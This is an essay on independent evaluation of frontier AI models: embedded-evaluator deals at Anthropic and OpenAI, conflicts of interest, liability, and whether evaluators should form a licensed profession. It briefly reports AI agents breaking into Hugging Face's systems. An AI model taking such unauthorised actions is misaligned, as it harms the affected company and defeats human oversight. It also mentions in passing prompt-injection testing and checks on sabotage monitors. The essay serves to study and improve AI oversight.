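These questions became urgent in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper argues that many risks depend on how developers use and control models internally, and it recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

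Evaluators soon published conditions of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Drawing on auditing practice in other industries, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This would resemble a financial audit, in which the auditor tests statements made by the company.

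Anthropic's first choice didn't fit the letter's conditions well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and said it would pay for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success. Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to restrict this kind of relationship, though the relationship doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be biased.

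The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control in early October. The companies feared reports could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

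The terms that followed varied widely. The details below come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
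| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Approval before publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, for four months | Which staff it can interview; information withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | The approvals |

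OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, with METR and the AI research company Goodfire as the other two assessors. Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms didn't meet the promise. Narrow access may be enough to test a specific claim, such as whether a monitor would catch a certain kind of sabotage, but it is a poor way to find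 problems that the company hasn't noticed or doesn't want to mention, because the employees who know about them may not be on the approved list.

Goodfire's role combines fixing models with reporting on them, two jobs that auditors try to keep apart. It will help OpenAI debug its models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The work may well make the models safer, but if Goodfire later gave an opinion on them, it would partly be judging its own fixes.

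METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November, was the first major report under Anthropic's new terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it had to leave out.

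The report can still be useful despite its secrecy. Auditors of company accounts also keep their working papers confidential, and investors still rely on their opinions. But those auditors follow published standards, hold licences and face inspectors who can read the papers. METR's readers have to depend much more on its reputation.

An evaluator can also lose independence without taking any money. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. A company that must have its accounts audited can replace its auditor but can't go without one. AI developers can mostly still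 choose to have no outside evaluator, at least until laws such as the one in Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028, take effect.

### Liability for a wrong opinion

Auditors also have reason to be careful because they can be sued. A wrong opinion isn't enough to make an auditor liable for negligence, since a careful auditor can be unlucky. Suppose the firm approves an agent only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is above 79%. An agent whose true success rate is just under 79% would still pass by chance about one time in 40. To tell negligence from bad luck, a court needs to know what competent work looks like, and AI assurance has few agreed standards.

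If a system passes an evaluation and then causes harm, it is almost entirely unresolved whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable, according to Fathom. This uncertainty discourages firms from entering the field and makes the work hard to insure. Brown would like insurance designed specifically for AI assurers. Kalkar and colleagues note that a draft US federal bill would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract more evaluators, but it would also protect careless firms.

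The assurance firm's liability may do little for the people the agent harms. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the audited accounts when buying shares. A customer whose valid claim the agent refused could face a similar obstacle in suing the assurance firm, and would probably do better to pursue the insurer. The insurer's contract with the firm should therefore state who may rely on the opinion and how much the firm will pay if its work is negligent.

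### How far the accountants' claim goes

Accountants don't claim to have all the skills needed for AI assurance. At a conference held by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the AI governance specialist Cari Miller called AI assurance a "team sport" and said that anyone assessing a system's performance would need to be a data scientist (*Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, ICAEW, 2025). A partner at the accounting firm EY added that people who assure AI systems should at least have used them and been involved in building them.

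Auditors already work with specialists. When a company owes large pensions, the auditor may hire an actuary to check the estimate but remains solely responsible for the opinion. An accountant could sign an opinion on the insurance agent in the same way, with statisticians, engineers and adjusters supplying the evidence. The arrangement works for pensions because they are usually one part of the accounts and the auditor understands the rest. In an AI evaluation, the specialists would produce nearly all the evidence, and the accountant might be unable to tell good work from bad. An accountant could have confirmed that Anthropic's staff survey took place and that the report quoted it accurately, but METR's criticism depended on knowing how such surveys can produce misleading results.

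The specialists' evidence can also be weak. Mother Jones reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An accountant's signature on their report would not have made that analysis more reliable.

Accountants have the strongest claim to set the terms of an engagement, police conflicts of interest and word the conclusion, but a weak claim to judge the evidence unless they learn much more about AI. The insurer could hire an accounting firm that has no other business with the supplier, and require the lead statistician, engineer and adjuster to co-sign any favourable opinion before the firm issues it.

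## The arguments for and against a separate profession

An accountant, an engineer, a statistician and an adjuster could evaluate the insurance agent together, each under the rules of their own occupation. Some people think this isn't enough and want evaluators who train specifically for this work, prove that they can do it, and answer to a professional body if they do it badly.

### What makes an occupation a profession

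Members of a profession control who may use a title or do certain work, and they can expel people who do it badly. People can do a job full time, and do it well, without belonging to a profession. Members of a research field share questions and methods, but nobody needs permission to join. For example, anyone may publish a paper on kidney disease, but only a licensed clinician may prescribe treatment for it.

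In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky compared the histories of American occupations and found that the established professions had developed in a similar order. People first began to do the work full time, then set up training, formed associations, won legal protection and finally adopted a formal code of ethics. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses his account to define professionalisation in AI assurance. AI evaluation has only reached the early stages. It has full-time workers, some courses and a few associations, but no body that can stop an incompetent evaluator from practising.

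Wilensky also thought that a profession's knowledge must be neither too vague nor too narrow. If it is too vague, outsiders believe they have it already. If it is so narrow that people can learn it as a set of rules, employers can train almost anyone to do the job.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to diagnose and treat a certain kind of problem. They defend it in the workplace, before the public and in law. A dispute can end with one group working under another, as nurses traditionally did under doctors, or with two groups dividing the work. On Abbott's account, AI evaluators will become a profession only if they can defend a jurisdiction against the statisticians, engineers and auditors who already do parts of the job.

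The case for a separate profession depends on five claims: the work is distinct, no existing profession covers it, buyers can't judge its quality, examiners can specify and test competence, and the gains outweigh the drawbacks of restricting entry.

### Is the work distinct?

Fathom calls AI evaluation a new discipline that borrows from software testing, statistics and auditing but "cannot be reduced to any of them". Its reasons are that the same input can produce different outputs, evaluators often can't see how a model reaches an answer, and agents act through long chains of decisions. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Chowdhury made a similar argument at a workshop in October 2024. She said AI evaluation is more complex than software testing, partly because it is hard to identify the harm a system does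 and how it comes about.

None of these properties is unique to AI. A person who takes a psychological test may also answer differently on another day, has thoughts nobody can inspect, and makes long chains of decisions. Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told the same workshop that discovering vulnerabilities in AI is very similar to discovering them in software, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

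Ellis and Chowdhury may both be right, because they have different tasks in mind. A tester who hides an order to pay in an appeal letter works much like someone who probes a website for weaknesses. But a tester who wants to know how often the agent refuses valid claims has to estimate a rate and defend an answer key, which security testers seldom do. Elicitation is also unusual, because a psychologist can encourage a test-taker to try harder but can't fine-tune them or give them new tools and repeat the test.

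AI evaluation may be distinct work and still be too varied for one profession. A practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, someone who tests hiring tools and someone who tests autonomous agents have much less in common than a shared job title would suggest. Surgeons and psychiatrists also do very different work, but they all learn anatomy and physiology first. AI evaluators would have to agree on a similar common foundation, and the obvious candidates are measurement, statistics and experimental design.

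### Do the existing professions leave a gap?

Every discipline that could claim to lead the evaluation of the insurance agent lacks something important. For instance, many psychometricians can't build a test harness, and many auditors can't judge the evidence it produces. Advocates of a new profession conclude that nobody covers the whole job.

But an operation requires a surgeon, an anaesthetist and several nurses, and their jobs remain separate. AI evaluation may call for an even wider range of people. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, list experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety. No course could make one person an expert in all of these.

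Existing professions can also expand to take on new work. In the years after X-rays were discovered in 1895, doctors, photographers and engineers all took X-ray images. Doctors then made interpreting the images a medical specialism, while radiographers and medical physicists developed separate occupations around the machines. Statisticians or auditors could similarly expand their work to include testing AI systems.

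A mixed team can still miss a fault that no member's job covers. Suppose the harness drops the last page of every policy. The adjuster writes the answer key from the complete policies, the statistician calculates a correct interval from the scores, and the engineer confirms that every case ran without an error. All three have done their jobs properly, but the agent's score is wrong because the agent never received the exclusions on the last page. Someone has to be responsible for checking how the parts fit together, which is a good argument for training lead evaluators but a weak one for replacing the specialists who work with them.

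### Can buyers judge the quality of the work?

Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that he feels bad for clients because they can't tell which firms are able to do the work. Economists have studied this problem since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. When buyers can't recognise quality, they won't pay enough for it, and good sellers leave.

Suppose a careful evaluation is worth £150,000 to the insurer and costs a firm £110,000 to carry out, while a careless one is worth £50,000 and costs £40,000. If half the firms are careful and the insurer can't tell which, it will pay at most £100,000, the average value of an evaluation. Careful firms would lose money at that price, so only careless firms remain.

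A certificate can solve this problem if it is hard enough to get. If 90% of careful firms qualify and 30% of careless ones do, the share of careful firms among those with a certificate is:

0.90/(0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

An evaluation by a certified firm is then worth £125,000 on average, and careful firms can stay in business. But if 60% of careless firms also qualify, the share of certified firms that are careful falls to 60% and the average value to £110,000. Careful firms then make no profit, even before paying for the certificate.

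Buyers have other ways to judge evaluators. METR and Apollo Research publish much of their work, so other researchers can criticise it, and a large company can go to one of the few well-known evaluators. Fathom replies that these methods don't scale, which seems right for a medium-sized insurer that needs an evaluation next month.

Certificates can be as hard to judge as the firms themselves. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said it is hard to tell the certificates that imply real ability from those that "just look nice". Another said that people with a lot of experience don't need one more certification. If the best evaluators don't get certified, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

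### Can anyone specify and test competence?

*Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, has the most direct evidence on this question. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers interviewed 15 people who audit AI systems, evaluate models, write technical standards or provide training and certification.

The interviewees agreed that people who assure AI systems need technical skill, an understanding of law and policy, and experience in risk management. They disagreed about how to apply this knowledge and how much of each is necessary, and they didn't share a definition of the job. Several with backgrounds in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for an examination with precise rules, but others used it as shorthand when talking to clients.

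They also thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three areas, so they preferred teams of specialists to generalists who know a little about each. This complicates licensing individuals, because an exam can show that a lawyer knows the law and an engineer can code, but not that the two can work together. Groves and colleagues point out that specialists also need to explain their work to one another, and they recommend separate certification "tracks" for different skills instead of one certificate for everyone.

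Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are. The study mostly uses phrases such as "nearly all" and "many" instead of counts. Even if ten of 15 randomly chosen participants had preferred teams, the share in the whole field could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The sample wasn't random, and it included people from organisations that sell training and certification. Several participants suggested that their own organisation was best placed to set standards or certify others. The researchers list no group made up of companies that buy evaluations or people affected by AI decisions, so the finding that professionalisation would increase customers' confidence comes mainly from the sellers. Groves and colleagues describe their evidence as partial.

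Employers, however, already test competence with take-home tests and work trials. A professional body would find this harder, because its exam would have to suit every employer and remain valid for years. One interviewee said a certificate must be general enough to stay valid as the field changes and precise enough to mean something. Wilensky described almost the same difficulty 60 years earlier.

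### Do the gains outweigh the costs?

A professional body could guarantee a minimum level of skill and give evaluators a reason to resist a client. If a supplier asks an evaluator to leave out a bad result, she can reply that she would lose her licence. An employee without a licence can also refuse, but has a weaker reason to give.

Restricting entry also has drawbacks. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed research on American licensing laws and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, and with higher prices in nine of 11. These studies covered other occupations, and quality is difficult to measure, so the benefits could be larger in AI evaluation. But evaluators are already scarce, and Apollo Research hires self-taught people whom a licensing board might reject for lacking a degree.

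Heavy requirements can also leave the work to a few large firms. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, had in effect left that market to the four biggest accounting firms. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations commissioning an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

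Voluntary certification avoids most of these drawbacks, because evaluators can advertise a certificate but do not need one to work. However, it also gives up the main power of a licence, since someone who loses a certificate for misconduct can keep working. A compromise would be to require a licence only for people who sign legally required audits, as many countries do for company accounts.

### The licence that few software engineers wanted

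Software engineers tried to become a licensed profession before AI evaluators considered it. In the 1990s, two American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, worked together on a code of ethics and a description of what software engineers should know. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998.

The ACM's members were divided over licensing, which some, such as the computer scientist David Parnas, supported. In 1999 the ACM's leaders decided to oppose it because they thought it was premature and would not make software more reliable, and the ACM withdrew from the joint work the following year. The IEEE Computer Society continued and helped develop a national licensing exam.

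NCEES, the national council that ran the exam, first offered it in April 2013. Over five sittings, 81 candidates took it, in a country with more than a million software developers. NCEES withdrew the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

The exam failed for lack of candidates, not because licensed engineers wrote worse code, so it doesn't prove that software work can't become a profession, as is sometimes claimed. Few employers asked for the licence, and American states generally don't require one from engineers who work on their own company's products. Candidates usually also needed years of experience, often under licensed engineers, who were rare in software. The code of ethics, which required neither a licence nor supervised experience, outlived the exam.

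A certificate for AI evaluators could face the same lack of demand, since none of the frontier employers discussed earlier asks for one. The difference is that some governments now plan to require outside audits of AI developers. If the laws also specify who may carry out the audits, candidates will have a reason to take a certification exam regardless of its quality.

### Certified experts in an unproven method

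Even a credential that attracts experts can certify them in an unsound method, as happened in forensic science. In 1976 American forensic dentists set up a board to certify members of their speciality, and certified dentists later testified in court that a bite mark matched a defendant's teeth. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president concluded that bite-mark analysis was not scientifically valid.

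The council described a study in which 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. For each one, they said whether they had enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite and whether it had distinct features. At least 90% of the examiners agreed on all three questions for only eight injuries, and the study hadn't yet asked them to match a bite to anybody's teeth. Their credentials had probably made juries trust the method more without improving it.

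Kalkar and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI between showing that an evaluator can apply a method properly and showing that the method can support the conclusion. They want separate institutions to validate methods, and they want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question.

Many AI evaluation methods are in this condition. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators said that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex.

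A certification exam could keep evaluation methods in use long after researchers have abandoned them. Someone writing a syllabus in 2024 could reasonably have included SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had stopped recommending the benchmark by early 2026, but people who had passed the exam would still be certified.

The people interviewed for *Going pro?* disagreed about whether to wait for better standards. Some thought that even imperfect standards would give the field a shared direction, while others feared that they would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise. A professional body could reduce that danger by testing judgement more than technique. Forensic dentists might have done better if their examiners had asked them for evidence that their method worked. In AI evaluation, examiners could show candidates a report that gives a narrow confidence interval for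 a score based on a faulty answer key, and ask whether they would sign it. That question would stay useful after the benchmark had gone out of date.

### A small circle of evaluators

A profession is also a social group, and critics think AI evaluators are too close to the people they evaluate. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and staff at frontier companies (quoted by Kalkar and colleagues). The two groups share friends, professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI. The paper warns that this could create a "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny. Its introduction adds that a badly designed system of assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

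Shared beliefs reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. Both will miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but about 20% of the time if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned the same methods from the same people.

Bak-Coleman (2026) is harsher in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, have substantial ties to AI companies through billionaire donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between them. In his reading, the forum's independence rules don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. These gaps would matter, but they don't show that any particular finding was biased. METR is part of the same small community, yet it has publicly judged an Anthropic risk report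 inadequate.

A profession could make the problem better or worse. An open exam would give people outside these networks a way in, and a professional body could impose a waiting period on evaluators who want to join a company they have assessed. But the first examiners would probably come from the existing circle. If they all think mainly about catastrophic risks, the syllabus may cover biological weapons at length and wrongly refused insurance claims very little, and later candidates would have to learn the examiners' priorities to pass. The founders could limit this by giving insurance regulators, disability groups and other outsiders a vote on the syllabus.

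### Evaluators and automation

Professions take a long time to build. In Wilensky's histories, a training school that started outside a university typically took two or three decades to affiliate with one. AI may take over much of an evaluator's current work well before then. Groves and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, and ask who should certify an AI system that evaluates other AI systems.

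Abbott observed that professions can lose work when somebody builds their knowledge into a machine. An evaluator who mainly writes harness code and reads transcripts risks losing work this way, because AI agents already do some of both. A licence based on those skills could be obsolete before the first candidates finish training.

Automation still leaves parts of the job to people, and may make those parts more important. Suppose an AI evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts on the insurance agent, 50 of them wrong, and a person checks a random 100. On average, she will find five errors. That gives her a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 45 errors will remain, and she has to decide whether the verdicts are still good enough to use. She also has to notice if the AI evaluator and the agent share a base model, since they may then make the same mistakes.

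Airlines still employ licensed pilots although autopilots do most of the flying, because somebody has to take over when the system fails and take responsibility for the flight. Evaluation could develop in the same way, though the comparison holds only if people can still spot the system's mistakes. If AI evaluators become much better than people at this, a human licence holder might add little except accountability, and society would have to decide whether that was reason enough to have one.

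### The alternatives

There are at least three other ways to organise the work, and a country could combine them.

| Arrangement | Who has to qualify | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licensed profession | Each evaluator | One person answers for the whole evaluation and can lose the right to practise | Fixes a syllabus while methods are still changing |
| Specialisms within existing professions | Statisticians, engineers, auditors and others, through their own bodies | Uses existing exams, codes and disciplinary procedures | Nobody may be responsible for faults between specialisms |
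| Accredited teams | The organisation | Fits work that needs several kinds of expert | The best people may leave while the accreditation remains |
| Open research field | Nobody | New people and methods can enter quickly | Buyers have little help in judging quality |

Specialisms would be the quickest to introduce. The Royal Statistical Society could add an AI qualification without waiting for engineers to agree, and its members would already be subject to its code of conduct. But a certified statistician could still approve a sound calculation based on results from a faulty test harness. Each body would also have an incentive to present its own part of the work as the most important.

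Accredited teams fit what the interviewees in *Going pro?* said about the work. Kalkar and colleagues would approve organisations only for particular kinds of evaluation, so a firm that can test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test the hacking ability of a frontier model. If no organisation has all the skills needed, several could work together, with one of them accountable for the result. The accrediting body could tie approval to named staff and review it when they leave, so that a firm could not rely on the reputation of former employees. Small firms may struggle to afford so many specialists, although subcontracting would help.

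*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* divides the work by task instead. It describes four arrangements: governments can develop tests themselves, work with contractors or fund third parties through grants, or AI companies can develop the tests. It gives nine criteria for matching each test to a capable and suitable developer. For example, a government laboratory might write a test that requires secret knowledge of weapons, while an academic group with a grant might study unfair refusals of insurance claims. This approach includes accreditation but doesn't require all evaluators to belong to one profession.

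Accredited teams with a trained and named lead seem a better choice than a licence for every evaluator, because they would give the insurer someone to hold responsible without requiring that person to be an expert in everything. The evidence is thin, because nobody seems to have compared the evaluations that licensed individuals, accredited teams and uncertified researchers produce for the same system. Licensing could become the better choice if researchers agree on a body of knowledge that every evaluator needs, and if people who have mastered it find more faults.

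Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it should still let people evaluate AI systems and publish their findings without a licence. The LessWrong audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which examined 100 of the benchmark's problems and published the faults, required none. A law restricting who may evaluate AI systems could stop such work, whereas one restricting only who may sign a required audit would not affect it.

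## What evaluators would have to learn and how their competence could be tested

If an accredited team must name a lead evaluator, somebody has to decide what that person should know and how to test that knowledge. At ICAEW's conference in May 2025, Cari Miller said, "There's no university course for this," and described her own training in AI assurance as self-paced. By spring 2026 a few courses in AI evaluation existed, but they were small and each left out part of the job.

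### University courses

Stanford University's *AI Measurement Science* (2026) is a graduate course with two 80-minute classes a week for one quarter. Students must already know machine learning, probability, linear algebra and Python. The course covers statistical models of test results, validity and reliability, and then benchmark design, incentives and governance. In one assignment, students judged six real claims about benchmarks on five kinds of validity and tested their arguments in a structured debate. In another, teams wrote software to predict results on new benchmark questions, and their grade depended partly on how well the software did on questions they hadn't seen.

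The course's textbook, from Stanford AIMS Lab, leaves out interpretability, law, systems that handle images or sound, and detailed treatment of any one field. But it suggests useful practical projects, such as flagging the 50 most suspicious questions in a benchmark and checking each by hand. Ethan Ho, one of the students who have gone beyond the book, built a small test of hacking agents in two simulated environments. He found that models that discovered more security flaws could also do more damage to the systems they were examining. Students get experience testing agents only if they choose a project like his.

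A second Stanford course, taught by Zrnic (2026), is closer to statistics. It covers "adaptive overfitting", which happens when developers adjust a system to the same test so often that the score stops predicting performance on new cases. Its problem sets combine mathematics with code.

A programme in Valencia comes closest to covering the whole job. *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, a post by one of the people setting it up, lists ten modules, each with a small practical project. They include experimental method, benchmarks, red-teaming, interpretability, governance and effects on society. Participants studied online for about 20 hours a week from February to April 2026, then met in Valencia for a week in May. Small teams also designed and ran an original evaluation with a mentor.

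*Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026), a participant's account of a pilot programme in AI evaluation, reports that more than 600 people applied for 40 places. Mason-Williams found the mixture of psychometrics, statistics, AI and human-computer interaction valuable, and says the programme made him better at judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to. None of the ten module titles mentions isolating a test environment or the duties of an independent examiner, though participants used the evaluation framework Inspect and may have covered both subjects under other titles. The organisers plan to turn the pilot into a full master's degree. They accept that people can do great work without academic credentials, but think credentials would help decision-makers know whom to trust.

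### Short courses and professional certificates

People who already have a job are more likely to take a short course. UL's *Become an AI Practitioner for Safety-Critical Systems* has six modules of about eight hours each over six weeks, and costs €1,690 at its offer price. Participants work on one example throughout, which is a good way to learn how the parts of a system fit together. The course teaches people to work with AI where a failure could injure someone, so it is probably better preparation for understanding an engineer's work than for designing an independent test of it. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, has a longer program, the *Trusted AI Advanced Master's Degree*, which it designed with the engineering school CentraleSupélec. The degree covers auditing as well as design and deployment, but its next intake has no date.

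Professional certificates take less time and reach more people. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one in AI governance (AIGP). The *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) describes a three-hour exam of 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30% of them connected to case studies. The IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* cut the subject areas from seven to four but kept the number of questions and the time limit. ExamPal, which sells practice questions, lists the four areas as the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, governing development, and governing deployment. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, roughly the hours in a week and a half of the Valencia programme.

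ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Its *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025) describes an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions, taken in two and a half hours. AI operations make up 46% of the exam, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. Candidates must already hold ISACA's general auditing certificate or another qualification on its list, which includes some in accounting. They should therefore know a good deal about evidence and independence, which the university courses hardly seem to teach.

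Neither exam requires a candidate to test an AI system. A good multiple-choice question can still assess judgement. It could describe 400 appeals from 40 policies and ask which of four confidence intervals is right for the 82% score. But the candidate can infer from the question that grouping by policy might matter. Someone who picks the right answer may not notice the same problem in a spreadsheet where nobody has pointed it out.

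### A common core and specialisms

No course described here clearly covers every step of an evaluation. The table presents a new proposal for a core set of skills, derived from those steps, which no course or professional body has adopted. Each row gives a skill that every evaluator would need and a task that could test it.

| Step | What every evaluator should be able to do | Practical task |
|---|---|---|
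| State the claim | Turn a vague aim into a claim that a test could disprove | Rewrite "The agent is good at appeals" |
| Choose the measure | Spot what a score leaves out and know which expert to ask | Criticise a benchmark's definition |
| Build the test | Write a small evaluation, isolate it and check it with dummy agents | Build a ten-case test from real files |
| Elicit performance | Try different prompts and tools, and record the effort | Improve a model's weak first score |
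| Run and score | Read transcripts and measure a model judge's error rates | Find the invalid runs among 50 logs |
| Estimate uncertainty | Calculate an interval that allows for grouped cases | Analyse raw results without hints |
| Rule out other explanations | Design a control experiment | Explain a surprisingly high score |
| Report | Word a conclusion that the evidence supports, and disclose conflicts of interest | Decide whether to sign a flawed report |

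The Valencia programme fits most of these subjects into about a quarter of a typical master's degree, so a core of similar length looks feasible. Nobody would become an expert in eight subjects in that time, but a lead evaluator only needs to know enough of each to recognise bad work and call in a specialist.

After the core training, evaluators could specialize in the separate tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend. These could cover technical testing, risk management and the legal side of an assessment, with different levels for newcomers and experienced practitioners. Many privacy professionals already train this way, starting with a general privacy certificate and adding a healthcare one if they move into hospitals.

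The same approach could produce a module for each field where people use AI. An insurance module might cover policy law, how adjusters handle claims and the harm caused by wrongful refusals. A biology module might cover laboratory practice and the handling of dangerous information, and a cybersecurity module might mostly teach how to attack systems without letting anything escape. The lead evaluator of the insurance agent would need the core, the technical track and the insurance module.

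Two of the student projects at Stanford University support the case for domain modules. Vasundhara Srinivasan analysed three benchmarks for agents and found that overall differences between agents explained less than 3% of the variation in results, while the fit between particular agents and particular tasks explained 7 to 23%. Garrett Alarcon tested 11 models on US military doctrine, and the two that had scored highest on public benchmarks came seventh and tenth. The exact order means little because there were so few models and their scores were mostly close together, but an evaluator who knows only general benchmarks could easily recommend the wrong agent for a specialised job.

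A general certificate could do harm if it makes people overconfident. Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate holder might wrongly declare a system safe in a field with risks the training never covered. A certificate should therefore list the tracks and fields the holder has qualified in, as a driving licence lists types of vehicle.

Modules would also make renewal easier. Privacy professionals renew one of IAPP's certificates every two years, and registered toxicologists in Britain recertify every five. The formula for a standard error won't change in five years, but advice on getting the best performance from a model may be out of date in months. It would make sense to renew the elicitation module every year and the statistics module much less often.

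### Knowledge, skill and accreditation

A certificate of knowledge, proof of practical skill and the accreditation of an organisation are different things, though people often confuse them. At a bus company, for example, drivers pass a theory test, which shows that they know the rules, and a driving test, which shows that they can handle a bus. The company itself needs a licence, which depends on matters such as how it maintains its vehicles. A driver's skill can't be inferred from the company's licence, nor can the quality of the company be inferred from the skill of one driver.

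In AI evaluation, the IAPP and ISACA exams test theory. An employer's take-home task or work trial is closer to a practical test, but it covers only the skills that employer wants. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. The word "certified" adds to the confusion because companies also use it for products. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

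The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards for the organisations involved. The table shows how four of them apply to the insurance agent.

| Standard | Which organisation it covers | What it governs | In the insurance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 | A body that certifies people | Impartial exams, defined competence and renewal of certificates | The institute that certifies the lead evaluator |
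| ISO/IEC 17025 | A testing or calibration laboratory | Competent staff, suitable methods and reliable results | The firm that runs the 400 appeals |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | An organiser of proficiency tests | Competence, impartiality and consistent operation | The organiser that checks whether the firm can find known faults |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that audits and certifies AI management systems | Competent auditors and consistent audits | The auditor that reviews how the supplier manages its AI |

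An organisation's management system is its policies and procedures, such as a rule on who must approve a change to the agent. An auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 could correctly certify the supplier's management system even if the agent decides appeals badly. ISO/IEC 17025 is closer to what the insurer needs, because it covers the laboratory's tests. But it was written for laboratories in general, so someone would have to specify what it requires of a test on a language model.

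Kalkar and colleagues propose connecting these layers. An accredited body would certify evaluators, and an organisation would keep its official status as a verifier only if its staff held current certificates. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

### Proficiency tests

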